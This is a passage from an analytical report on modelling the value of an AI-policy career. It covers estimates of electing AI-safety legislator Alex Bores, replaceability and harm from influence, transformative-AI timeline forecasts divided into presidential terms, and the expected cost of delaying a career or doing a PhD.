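*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) estimates the value of electing one politician who prioritizes AI safety. Bores, a New York state legislator, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in the House of Representatives. Neyman thought electing him would lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, by about 1 in 5,000. The estimate has four steps.

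1. Existential risk is about 5 percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI are generally wise than if they are generally unwise.
2. Congress accounts for about 10% of the government's actions on AI, weighted by importance.
3. Having Bores as a member would make Congress about 2% better on AI.
4. About half of his expected impact would come from outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary, so the result doubles.

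5% × 10% × 2% × 2 = 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000

All four numbers are Neyman's own judgements, but unlike a budget share, they cover every way a member can affect AI policy, including amendments and advice to colleagues. They also give the executive branch much more weight than Congress, which supports a high ratio for the top rank.

Neyman gave Bores a 4% chance of later reaching a cabinet-level post if he won the seat. If all of the extra half came through that chance, a cabinet post would be worth 25 times as much as the seat (1 ÷ 0.04, own arithmetic). The true figure would be lower, because Neyman also gave Bores a 2% chance of becoming a governor and a 0.2% chance of becoming president.

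Neyman also estimated that Bores's election might add about $50 million a year to funding for technical research on AI safety. 80,000 Hours thought a member could move $750 million a year, which Christiano's heaviest discount, 1/20, would reduce to $37.5 million for a narrow aim (own arithmetic). That is close to Neyman's figure, but both rest on guesses, so the agreement is only weak evidence for either.

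The most useful comparison for a career model is with other people's careers. Neyman estimated that donors could get Bores elected to Congress for $8.5 million, and that the same money could create about ten careers in AI governance. Having Bores in Congress was probably substantially better than those ten careers, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten, so one seat would be worth between 10 and 100 careers of people who would not otherwise have entered the field. If three promotions separate the typical holder of such a career from a member of Congress, each promotion multiplies influence by 2.2 to 4.6. If only two do, each multiplies it by 3.2 to 10 (own arithmetic). Neyman called the cost of creating a career an "admittedly wild guess".

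### The check on the estimate, and the 2026 race

The $8.5 million comes from a separate model of the election. Neyman put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes at 1.6%, and the cost of winning one more vote at $300. Winning 1,000 more votes would therefore cost $300,000 and raise the chance of victory by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point. Early donations attract endorsements, so Neyman counted money given on the first day as 2.5 times as valuable. After a small allowance for the other side's response, Neyman's estimate came to $85,000 per point.

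Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic spot check*, rebuilt this model with a range for most inputs. Neyman had given a 50% chance that the price was between $40,000 and $170,000. Dickens's 50% range was wider, $36,000 to $380,000, mostly because the cost of a vote was so uncertain. Dickens found the model's structure very reasonable but pointed out that it estimates the price of winning the seat, not how much a representative changes legislation or how much the legislation reduces risk. Dickens did not check those two effects, which a career model needs to estimate.

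Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, compared the hours needed to win the seat with the hours in a career. Shortly before the vote, Smith estimated that 750 hours of good canvassing would raise the chance of winning by one percentage point. At that rate, a certain win would take 75,000 hours, close to the 80,000 hours of a working life. If a seat is also worth at least ten careers, as Neyman thought, an hour of canvassing was worth at least ten hours of an ordinary AI governance career (own arithmetic). Canvassing could be worth that much for a few months in one close race, but it wouldn't be a career, since nobody can find such a race every year.

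In April 2026 Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* raised Bores's estimated chance of winning from 20% to 30%. It also raised the estimated value of a win. Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to strict AI regulation, had made Bores its main target, and the publicity would have made him a leading voice on AI among House Democrats.

Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won the general election in November. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a network of funds favoring AI regulation had spent about $13 million for Bores and Leading the Future about $8 million against him. A fund backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg had spent $10 million for Lasher. The loss is weak evidence against a forecast of 30% and no evidence about what the seat would have been worth.

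### Who would have held the post otherwise

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Bores therefore differed much less from Lasher on AI than from a typical member of Congress. If Lasher achieves half of what Bores would have (an invented share), the gain from electing Bores falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000.

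How much of a legislator's influence is replaceable depends on the kind of influence. Lasher may well vote as Bores would have on most AI bills, which would make nearly all the influence of Bores's vote replaceable. Bores's willingness to spend years on an AI bill that party leaders would rather avoid was probably much harder to replace, since Lasher campaigned mainly on housing, affordability and his long record in the party.

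80,000 Hours' *US electoral politics* argues that its readers have a good chance of being better officials than whoever they would replace, because they know more about catastrophic risks. It adds that people who disagree about which problems are most pressing may not accept this. Many offices also attract little or no competition, and in those races a candidate who cares about AI may well displace someone who has never thought about it.

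The discount is likely to differ between ranks. Entry-level jobs attract many able applicants, so the next best candidate is usually almost as good. Fewer people are qualified for senior AI posts, which could make each of them harder to replace. But if a president's first choice for a post declines, the president will probably pick someone with similar views.

Such differences change the influence ratio. Suppose the ratio is 3 before any discount, and the replacement effect removes 80% of a junior official's influence but only 60% of a senior official's. The senior official then adds 18 times as much as the junior one, instead of nine times. If the discounts are swapped, the senior official adds only 4.5 times as much (own arithmetic, with invented discounts).

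### When influence does harm

Someone who cares about the right problem can still make policy worse than a rival would have. A reader of Neyman's case for Bores worried about Bores's argument that winning the AI race requires safe AI. This argument might help weak or moderate regulation pass but make strong regulation less likely. If so, whether Bores would still have been better than the average Democrat would depend on how much each kind of regulation matters.

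A failed campaign for office can also do harm. Before the primary, Neyman explained that Leading the Future wanted to make an example of Bores. If he lost, other legislators might avoid AI safety for fear of the same attacks, whether or not the group's spending had caused his defeat. A campaign with a 30% chance of winning has negative expected value if the harm from a loss is more than 43% of the benefit from a win. With a 20% chance, the threshold is 25% (own arithmetic).

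The effect of the loss is still disputed. Axios concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his state Senate primary after the White House pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. An article posted by Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, quotes one supporter of regulation who would welcome another such fight because this one made AI safety more prominent. It also quotes the head of a technology industry group, who dismissed this as spin.

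*EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power* makes a more general objection. It followed the defeat of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate supported by effective altruists, whose movement tries to use evidence to do the most good. The essay argues that the effect of the movement seeking elected office would be somewhere between neutral and harmful, and that influencing existing officials would work better. One earlier argument for Flynn had multiplied a chance of success below 1% by the trillions of dollars that a pandemic prevention plan might save. Like the budget-share estimates, that calculation had no term for harm, so any chance of success, however small, added to the total.

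In the model, harm reduces I(r) and can make it negative. If an official makes policy better 60% of the time and worse by an equal amount 40% of the time, their net influence is 20% of the figure for their rank. If they make it better only 45% of the time, their net influence is −10% of that figure. With a ratio of 3, that is −0.1 in the junior rank, −0.9 in the senior rank and −2.7 at the top (own arithmetic, with invented inputs). Promotion multiplies harm by the same factor as benefit.

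An official who becomes unsure about a policy can stop pushing it, and Christiano counted this as a protection against doing harm. But it works only if officials notice their mistakes. A 24-year-old can't be sure their judgement on AI policy will be good 15 years from now, so the estimate for the senior and top ranks should include some chance of negative influence.

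## Forecasts of when transformative AI arrives

The last input to the formula is P(t), the chance that transformative AI arrives in each period. Far more people have forecast this than have estimated promotion rates or influence. Their dates differ by decades, partly because they are forecasting different events.

### The forecasts available in late 2026

Ord's essay for Forethought gives Ord's own distribution and one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, last revised its forecasts in August with *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a new forecast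 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, he interviewed Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress, for *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | What arrives | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
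| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | The same, if nothing slows development | November 2028 | 23% by the end of 2027 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the rate of technological progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, if before 2100 |
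| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | None given |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | "By 2030" | Plausibly as early as 2027 |

An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later. A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what people want.

Ord probably used an older forecast of Kokotajlo's. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for this milestone about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than the group expected. A reader's question to the AI Futures Project gives the August median as November 2028.

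The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. A modeler who uses them unchanged therefore assumes that policy won't delay AI, although the 24-year-old may hope to delay it by working in government. Suppose there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that governments slow development enough to rule out arrival before January 2029. A 50% chance of arrival by then falls to 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

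The panel's median of 2050 is also conditional on the milestone arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's conditional probabilities by 80% gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 (own arithmetic). Linear interpolation between the last two dates puts the 50% point at about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median was slightly earlier, at 2047.

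The panel's early probabilities may be too low. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model that reached 3.1 hours appeared before the survey closed. The panel's coding forecast was therefore poor, though this is weaker evidence of how soon AI will outperform lawyers and managers.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about whether AI can keep speeding up AI research without more chips or data. Erdil sees about a 20% chance that this produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. Even Erdil now expects AI to advance sooner than before, since Ord's essay quotes Erdil's previous median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Patel's forecast has moved more. Earlier this year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least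 most of a decade away, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. Patel's new forecast of "by 2030" has no probability attached, so it can't go into the formula unless someone guesses how sure Patel is.

### Why the medians do not share a scale

Kokotajlo's forecast of 2028 and the panel's forecast of 2050 are for different events. Kokotajlo's standard of ability is higher, since the AI has to match top experts, while the panel's AI has to beat only the 90th percentile. But an AI that never left a company's laboratory could meet Kokotajlo's definition. The panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale and to cost no more than five times as much as human labor, and the panel's date is the year in which most panelists would agree that such a system exists. Any of these conditions could add years to the panel's forecast.

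The panel's forecasts depend heavily on how transformative AI is defined. The experts also forecast where AI would fall on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the experts gave AI a 24% chance of ending up at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of ending up at level 10. If transformative AI means level 9 or above, they gave it a 35% chance of arriving by 2040, compared with roughly 20% for the milestone about professionals. Including level 8 raises the 35% to 70%.

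Automated AI research is a third kind of milestone. Kokotajlo thinks it is slightly more likely than not to arrive in 2027, and Patel expects AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years. But *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) rejects the idea that current models could automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities. AI research may be automated years before most other office work because AI companies can test many research ideas by running them, while a lawyer's advice can seldom be tested this way.

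A modeler who starts from a forecast of an earlier milestone also needs a distribution for the gap between that milestone and transformative AI. Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, gives a 60% chance that an Automated Coder arrives by January 2030. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the gap has an even chance of being two years or less (an invented figure), the chance of transformative AI by January 2032 is at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

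Forecasters disagree about the gap between milestones, so adding the same number of years to everyone's median doesn't make their forecasts comparable. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland, another member of the group, but AI that matches top experts later. The forecasting company FutureSearch compares several people's dates under a single definition and admits that the definition doesn't fit some of them well.

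### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord argues for broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people from different fields still disagree, so anyone who allows only a narrow range of dates must think it very unlikely that those who disagree have better judgment. Many of those people also have broad distributions. Kokotajlo is known for early dates, but in the forecast of his that Ord quotes, the most likely year is 2028 and the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The research group Epoch AI summarized leading estimates in 2023, and every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

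The history of these forecasts supports Ord. Over five years, the average expected time until artificial general intelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. In surveys of AI researchers, the expected time fell by about 30% between 2022 and 2023. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model and most of their evidence, but their median forecasts have not converged. When a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed this out, Kokotajlo replied that this was "increasingly causing" him "angst".

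Some of the breadth comes from differing definitions of transformative AI, though. If one forecaster means the automation of remote jobs and another means a doubling of technological progress, a mixture of their distributions will be wider than their disagreement about either event warrants. Ord's argument rules out a narrow distribution, but it doesn't show how much of the probability should fall before 2030.

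One reader who replied to the essay accepted much of it but still gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, and thought that deferring to other experts barely changed these estimates. The distribution is broad, with half of the probability more than five years away, but it puts a lot of weight on the years before a newcomer to government has much influence. The reader also thought that work aimed at early arrival had more leverage, which is a separate argument from the forecast.

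Another reader objected that Ord's examples of transformative AI could arrive years apart, and that people might argue for years about whether AI had become able to take over the world. Ord agreed that the examples were vague but knew of no precise milestone that would serve the same purpose. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on how hard the last few jobs are to automate. Planners would also need to know how that date relates to the date by which their work must have had its effect. Ord's choice seems right for a career model, since a precise forecast of some other event would still have to be converted into a forecast of that deadline.

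A more sceptical reader of the AI Futures Project rejected such probabilities altogether, arguing that an unprecedented event has no known distribution. The reader dismissed Kokotajlo's move from 25% to 23% for the end of 2027 as meaningless, and a change of two points hardly affects the value of a career. But the 24-year-old still has to choose a job, and turning down a government job because AI may arrive too soon assumes some probability that it will.

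### Dividing a distribution into presidential terms

Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. These probabilities are the P(t) values in the snapshot model. The table also gives S(t), the weight in the cumulative model, and each term's hazard, P(t) ÷ S(t), which is the chance of arrival in that term if it has not arrived earlier.

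| Period | P(t) | S(t) | Conditional chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 72% | 35/72 = 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 37% | 13/37 = 35% |
| Late tail | 24% | 24% | – |

The probability that transformative AI arrives in the third term is less than half that for the first, but the chance conditional on it not arriving earlier is higher. However, the periods differ in length, because only about three years of the current term remained when Ord wrote. A 49% chance over four years implies a yearly hazard h of about 15%, since 1 − (1 − h)⁴ = 0.49. The hazards for the first and third periods are both about 10% (own arithmetic).

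Presidential terms are suitable periods for modelling a policy career because several of the model's other inputs change when a term ends. Appointees leave, another party may fill the senior posts, and career officials may lose theirs. For someone who starts in January 2027, the three terms end after about two, six and ten years of work. Based on the ranges estimated earlier, that person is junior throughout the first term, may reach the middle rank in the second, and could reach a senior post late in the third through Congress or an appointment. A career civil servant would reach a senior post only in the late tail. A British model would need different periods because general elections there have no fixed date.

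The 24-year-old also needs to remove the part of the forecast that has already passed. If 5 of the 28 points covered arrival in 2026 (an invented figure), the remaining 95 points rescale to 24%, 37%, 14% and 25%. The conditional chances for the later terms stay at 49% and 35%, because they already assume transformative AI has not arrived by January 2029.

This makes the conditional chances useful for updating an old forecast. Kokotajlo's August median puts about half of the probability in the current term. If the later conditional chances are unchanged, the next term gets 49% of the remaining 50 percentage points, or 24, and the third gets 35% of the remaining 26, or 9. That leaves 17% for the late tail.

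Ord's distribution can be divided in the same way, but with more guesswork. It gives a 10% chance within three years, 20% within five and 50% by 2038. A straight line between the last two points gives about 29% by January 2033 and 46% by January 2037. The last row assumes that the panel's probability rises in a straight line from zero in May 2026 to 20% at the start of 2039. All the arithmetic is this report's own.

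| Forecast | To January 2029 | 2029–2033 | 2033–2037 | Late tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | 28% | 35% | 13% | 24% |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026, extended | 50% | 24% | 9% | 17% |
| Ord | 10% | 19% | 17% | 54% |
| Expert panel | 4% | 7% | 6% | 83% |

The late tail ranges from 17% to 83%. Relative to what a senior post is worth, that range is far wider than for any earlier period. Some of the difference comes from definitions. If the panel's row used its 35% chance of level 9 or above by 2040, its late tail would be about 75%.

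Part of the late tail also falls after any career that starts now would end. Ord's distribution puts 50% of its probability after 2038 and 10% after about 2126, which implies an average hazard of 1.8% a year. At that rate, about 28% remains in 2070, when the 24-year-old is 67 (own arithmetic), so roughly half of Ord's 54% would fall after the person retires. The share is smaller if, as seems likely, the hazard is higher in the 2040s than in the following century.

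Ord suggests that a mixture of several experts' distributions would be a reasonable forecast. An equal mixture of Ord's own distribution and the older Kokotajlo distribution has a late tail of 39%. A modeler can also run each distribution separately to see whether the choice of forecaster changes the conclusion. The average of the separate results equals the result for the mixture, because the value of a career is a weighted sum of the probabilities.

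### How METR's findings change the early years

Most of these forecasts predate two reports published in November 2026 by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR observed no bottleneck to further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

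*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. In April, Kokotajlo thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of about a year at 80% success. The best model in May 2026 had a horizon of 3.1 hours at that success rate. If that doubles every four months, it will reach a working year of 2,000 hours after about 37 months, in mid-2029 (own arithmetic).

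The AI Futures Project now doubts that any particular time horizon marks the arrival of an Automated Coder. It prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder around May 2028. Replacing the August estimate with the uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April gives autumn 2027, and replacing it with Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 gives spring 2030 (own arithmetic).

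Extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement and acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Halstead thought the model's nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 was too confident and lowered it to 80%.

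AI is also weaker at work that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's findings are therefore strong evidence that AI will soon automate much of AI research, but weaker evidence about when it will transform everything else.

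In the model, the findings should move probability from the late tail to the next two terms. Suppose they are twice as likely if transformative AI arrives before January 2033 than if it arrives later (an invented figure). Doubling the first two figures in Ord's row and dividing all four by the new total of 129 gives 16%, 29%, 13% and 42% (own arithmetic). The last figure is the late tail, down from 54%. The findings would have to be about five times as likely with arrival before 2033 to reduce it to the 24% in Kokotajlo's older forecast.

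## What a year's delay costs under a single date and under a distribution

The 24-year-old could also enter government a year later, after a fellowship, a degree or some other project. Every promotion then comes a year later, and the person loses the last year of work before transformative AI arrives, which is usually the most influential. That loss depends heavily on whether the forecast is a single date or a distribution. Someone who treats a 20-year median as a certain date can overstate the loss about threefold.

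### The 2022 exchange

In a footnote to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, Trevor Levin (tlevin, 2022) estimated how much impact a year's delay would lose. The post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, urged people to try technical research on AI safety for a few months before ruling it out. A common argument for community-building, which means recruiting other people to the cause, is that someone who spends 5% of a career on it only has to bring in people who will do 5% as much as the recruiter would do in a whole career. Levin objected that a year spent recruiting now takes away the last year of a person's impact, not the first, so the bar could be much higher than 5%.

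Levin estimated that a year's delay in a policy career reduces lifetime impact by 10–20%. This is based on a model in which AI arrives in roughly 20 years and the person gets about four promotions before then, each tripling their impact. Varying the timing of the promotions reproduces the range (own arithmetic). If a promotion comes every four years, the person spends four years at each of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 units of impact per year, for a total of 484. A year's delay removes one of the years at 81, or 17% of the total. If promotions come every three years, the person has eight years at the top and the loss is 10.5%. If impact rises smoothly to 81 over the 20 years, the loss is 20%.

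Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied two days later that this works only if AI is certain to arrive in year 20. For most people, 20 years is a median, which leaves a 50% chance that AI arrives later. Those later years add a lot of expected value because the person would be very productive by then. Todd suggested a constant yearly hazard instead. A hazard of about 3.5% gives a 50% chance of arrival within 20 years, and about 6.5% gives the same chance within ten.

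Todd then tried a hazard of 5%, with impact growing by 30% a year until it reached 100 times its starting level. A year's delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%, so a year spent building career capital would be worthwhile if it raised later impact by about 7%, which Todd thought might be quite achievable. At the top of Levin's range, the year would have to raise later impact by 25%.

Levin accepted the criticism and had already tried to replace the single date with a distribution, but gave up when the results made no sense. Levin still thought a constant 5% was too simple, because the conventional view in 2022 was that the risk would stay low for about a decade and rise in the 2030s. On that view, a constant 5% would discount work done in the 2020s too heavily. It would undervalue a year of community-building, which produces new technical researchers within a few years, and so favor starting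 the policy career at once.

When Todd reran the calculation with a hazard of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, the loss from a year's delay rose to 8%. Todd added that community-building may need its own discount rate, because its value depends on how the movement grows. If growth will level off, recruiting a year earlier brings the plateau forward. If the movement is still growing exponentially when AI arrives, recruiting a year earlier is worth roughly that year's growth rate.

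### Why the two estimates differ

Levin and Todd assumed similar careers. Todd's curve reaches its limit of 100 in year 19, and Levin's four promotions multiply impact by 81. A short derivation shows that nearly all of the gap between their results comes from their timeline assumptions. The arithmetic throughout is this report's own.

Suppose first that transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of year 20. On Todd's curve, the first 18 years of work add up to 372 units and the last two add 100 each, for a total of 572. Someone who starts a year late does the same work in the same order but never reaches the last year, so they lose 100 of the 572 units, or 17.5%. If impact were the same every year, they would lose 1 in 20, or 5%.

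Now suppose the hazard is 5% every year. The late starter again does the same work in the same order, but there is one more year before each year of work in which transformative AI might arrive. Each year of work therefore loses 5% of its expected value, whether it is the first or the thirtieth, so the whole career loses 5% whatever the growth rate.

Someone willing to retire a year later loses exactly 5% of their expected value by delaying a year. Someone who will retire on a fixed date loses more, because the delay also removes their final year of work. Over a 40-year career on Todd's curve, that year holds 1.9% of the expected value, so the total loss is 5% of the other 98.1% plus all of the 1.9%, or 6.8%. A career of about 42 years gives Todd's 6.6%. The fixed retirement date matters more when influence keeps rising to the end. If influence grows 10% a year without limit, the final year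 holds about 5% of the expected value, and the total loss rises to 9.9%.

The general rule covers all of these cases. Let I(k) be the person's influence in their k-th year of work, S(k) the chance that transformative AI has not arrived before that year, and h(k) that year's hazard. The career is worth V, the sum of S(k) × I(k) over all years. A year's delay multiplies the value of each year's work by 1 − h(k), so:

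cost of a year's delay = Σ over years k of h(k) × S(k) × I(k) ÷ V

A year's delay reduces a career's expected value by a percentage equal to the average of the yearly hazards, with each year weighted by its share of that value. The final year before a fixed retirement date counts as a 100% hazard, because someone who starts late never works it. In the extreme case of a known arrival date, the hazard is zero in every year except the last, when it is 100%.

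The table applies the rule to a 40-year career on Todd's growth curve.

| Yearly hazard | Median arrival | Cost of a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, then certain arrival at the end of year 20 | 20 years | 17.5% |
| 3.5% | 19 years | 5.8% |
| 5% | 14 years | 6.8% |
| 6.5% | 10 years | 7.8% |
| 2% for ten years, then 7% | 17 years | 8.0% |

The top two rows have almost the same median, but the loss from a year's delay is three times as large in the first. With a constant 3.5% hazard, about 68% of the career's expected value comes after year 20, in years that have no value under the single date. Todd thought it unwise to ignore those years.

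The last row explains Todd's revised figure. Its median is later than that of the constant 5% hazard, yet a year's delay loses more expected value. Only 5% of the career's expected value falls in the first ten years, so the 2% hazard barely affects the result, while the 7% hazard applies to nearly all the rest.

Todd's revision covers only half of Levin's comparison, since the lower early hazard also makes community-building more valuable. The lower hazard raises the loss from delaying the policy career from 49 to 60 times the person's first-year impact, an increase of 22%. A recruiting project that takes five years to produce results becomes 17% more valuable, because its chance of producing them in time rises from 77% to 90%. On these numbers, the two effects nearly cancel. Levin's objection favors community-building only if recruits take more than about six and a half years to become useful,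 and Levin expected them to take just a few.

Both writers used a cumulative model. Under a constant hazard, a snapshot model gives the same loss from delay as a cumulative one, but it can give a very different loss when the date is known. For example, on Todd's curve a late starter has already reached the limit of 100 when transformative AI arrives in year 20, so the snapshot model shows no loss.

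### When most of the risk comes early

Several current forecasts put the hazard highest in the next few years and lower afterwards, the opposite of what Levin described. A front-loaded case might have a hazard of 15% a year for six years and 4% a year after that (invented figures). Transformative AI then has a 62% chance of arriving within six years, with a median about four years away, so delay seems likely to greatly reduce a career's expected value.

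Over a 40-year career on Todd's curve, it costs about 6.3%, slightly less than the 6.8% under a constant 5% (own arithmetic).

| Years of work | Share of expected value | Hazard | Contribution to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 1.7% | 15% | 0.3 points |
| 7–39 | 96.1% | 4% | 3.8 points |
| 40 | 2.2% | 100% (retirement) | 2.2 points |

About 98% of the expected value comes after year six, even though there is only a 38% chance of getting that far. A person on this curve produces so little value in the first six years that losing some of that work hardly matters. If transformative AI arrives during those six years, someone who started earlier also misses the most valuable part of the career.

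The result depends on influence growing steeply. Todd's curve fits someone who keeps being promoted. An average entrant's expected influence probably rises much more slowly, because the average includes people who stall or leave, and the odds of reaching a senior post are poor. The next table repeats the calculation for two flatter curves (this report's arithmetic, with invented growth rates).

| Growth in expected influence | Constant 5% hazard | 15% for six years, then 4% |
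|---|---|---|
| 30% a year, up to 100 times | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 10% a year, up to 5 times | 6.2% | 7.1% |
| None | 5.7% | 8.9% |

Someone whose influence never grows loses exactly the value of the first year of work by delaying a year. Under the front-loaded hazard, that person can expect about 11 years of work before transformative AI or retirement, compared with 17 under the constant one, so each year is a larger share of the total. An early peak in the hazard therefore increases the loss from delay for most people and slightly reduces it for those who rise fastest. But every loss in the table is below 9%, compared with 17.5% under the single date.

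The loss from delay is a share of the career's total value, and the front-loaded hazard reduces that value by 38% on Todd's curve, from 723 units to 448. Government can therefore be the wrong choice even for someone who is right to care little about a one-year delay.

How much the government career's 38% loss affects the choice depends on the alternative. A think-tank job with constant influence for 40 years loses 36%, so the comparison barely changes. A project whose benefits all come in the next two years loses only 5%, so its value relative to the government career rises by about half.

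### Longer delays for a degree

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, used a Metaculus forecast to test the common assumption that people who expect AI soon have no time for a PhD, which can take six years. The median date for artificial general intelligence was July 2027, but the chance of arrival in 2027 was only 7%. The chance of arrival after January 2029, then about six years away, was 41%, and there was a 9% chance that the question's conditions had already been met. Leaving out that 9%, a career that starts six years late keeps 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its value. The PhD would be worth the delay if it multiplied the person's impact by a little more than two.

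Lawsen's calculation is a snapshot model that assumes constant influence and counts only whether the person has started work when AI arrives. A cumulative model, which adds up impact over the years worked before AI arrives, gives a smaller loss (own arithmetic). The forecast implies that AI has about a 12.4% chance of arriving in each of the first six years, if it has not already arrived, and its 11% chance of no arrival before 2050 implies about 6.1% a year after that. At those rates, a 40-year career that starts six years late keeps 61% of its value on Todd's growth curve and 60% with no growth. The loss is smaller because if AI arrives within six years, someone who had started at once would have had only a few years of work anyway. Under this model, the PhD has to multiply impact by about 1.6 to make up for the delay.

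Lawsen did not think the 45% should be taken literally, because forecasts of this kind are unreliable. Lawsen argued that the extra uncertainty should flatten the distribution, which makes planning around the median even less sensible. But a flatter distribution can also put more weight on very early dates, which Lawsen counted as a point against waiting.

Lawsen mainly argued that personal fit matters more than timelines. PhDs vary widely in the supervision and support they offer and in whether the jobs that follow require one. Many people should not do one, whatever they think about AI. A PhD is also partly a job, since students produce research, so its six years should not be counted as empty.

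Tristan Cook, a commenter, agreed about personal fit but disagreed that timelines make little difference. Cook pointed out that forecast timelines had become much shorter, so fewer people should probably be doing PhDs than before, and each candidate should need a better fit to justify one. Lawsen thought the right number of people had changed less than Cook believed, and doubted that it was sensible to guide individuals by first deciding how many people should do PhDs.

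With a constant annual hazard of 3.5%, a six-year delay on Todd's curve is worth it if it multiplies later impact by at least 1.47. With a hazard of 6.5%, which brings the median forward from about 19 years to ten, it has to multiply later impact by 1.67 (own arithmetic). Cook is right that shorter timelines raise the bar, but they raise it by only about 14%. The small increase supports much of Lawsen's case, because one person may easily gain several times as much from a PhD as another. Treating the medians as certain dates makes timelines look far more important, because the delay would then have to multiply impact by 4.5 if AI arrived in exactly 20 years and by 6.9 if it arrived in exactly ten.

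Todd objected that the 45% also treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens, although earlier work is often worth more. Lawsen pointed out in reply that a PhD mostly replaces the most junior years of a career and the graduate starts at a higher level, so the degree doesn't push every later year back by six years. This matters more than Todd's objection when estimating the value lost by doing a degree.

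If that were completely true, the loss would be close to zero. Under Todd's curve and the 2023 Metaculus forecast, the first six years of a career account for 2.3% of its expected value. A graduate who joins at the level of someone with six years' experience loses only that 2.3%, while one who must start at the bottom loses 39% (own arithmetic). The graduate's starting level therefore matters much more than the length of the degree.

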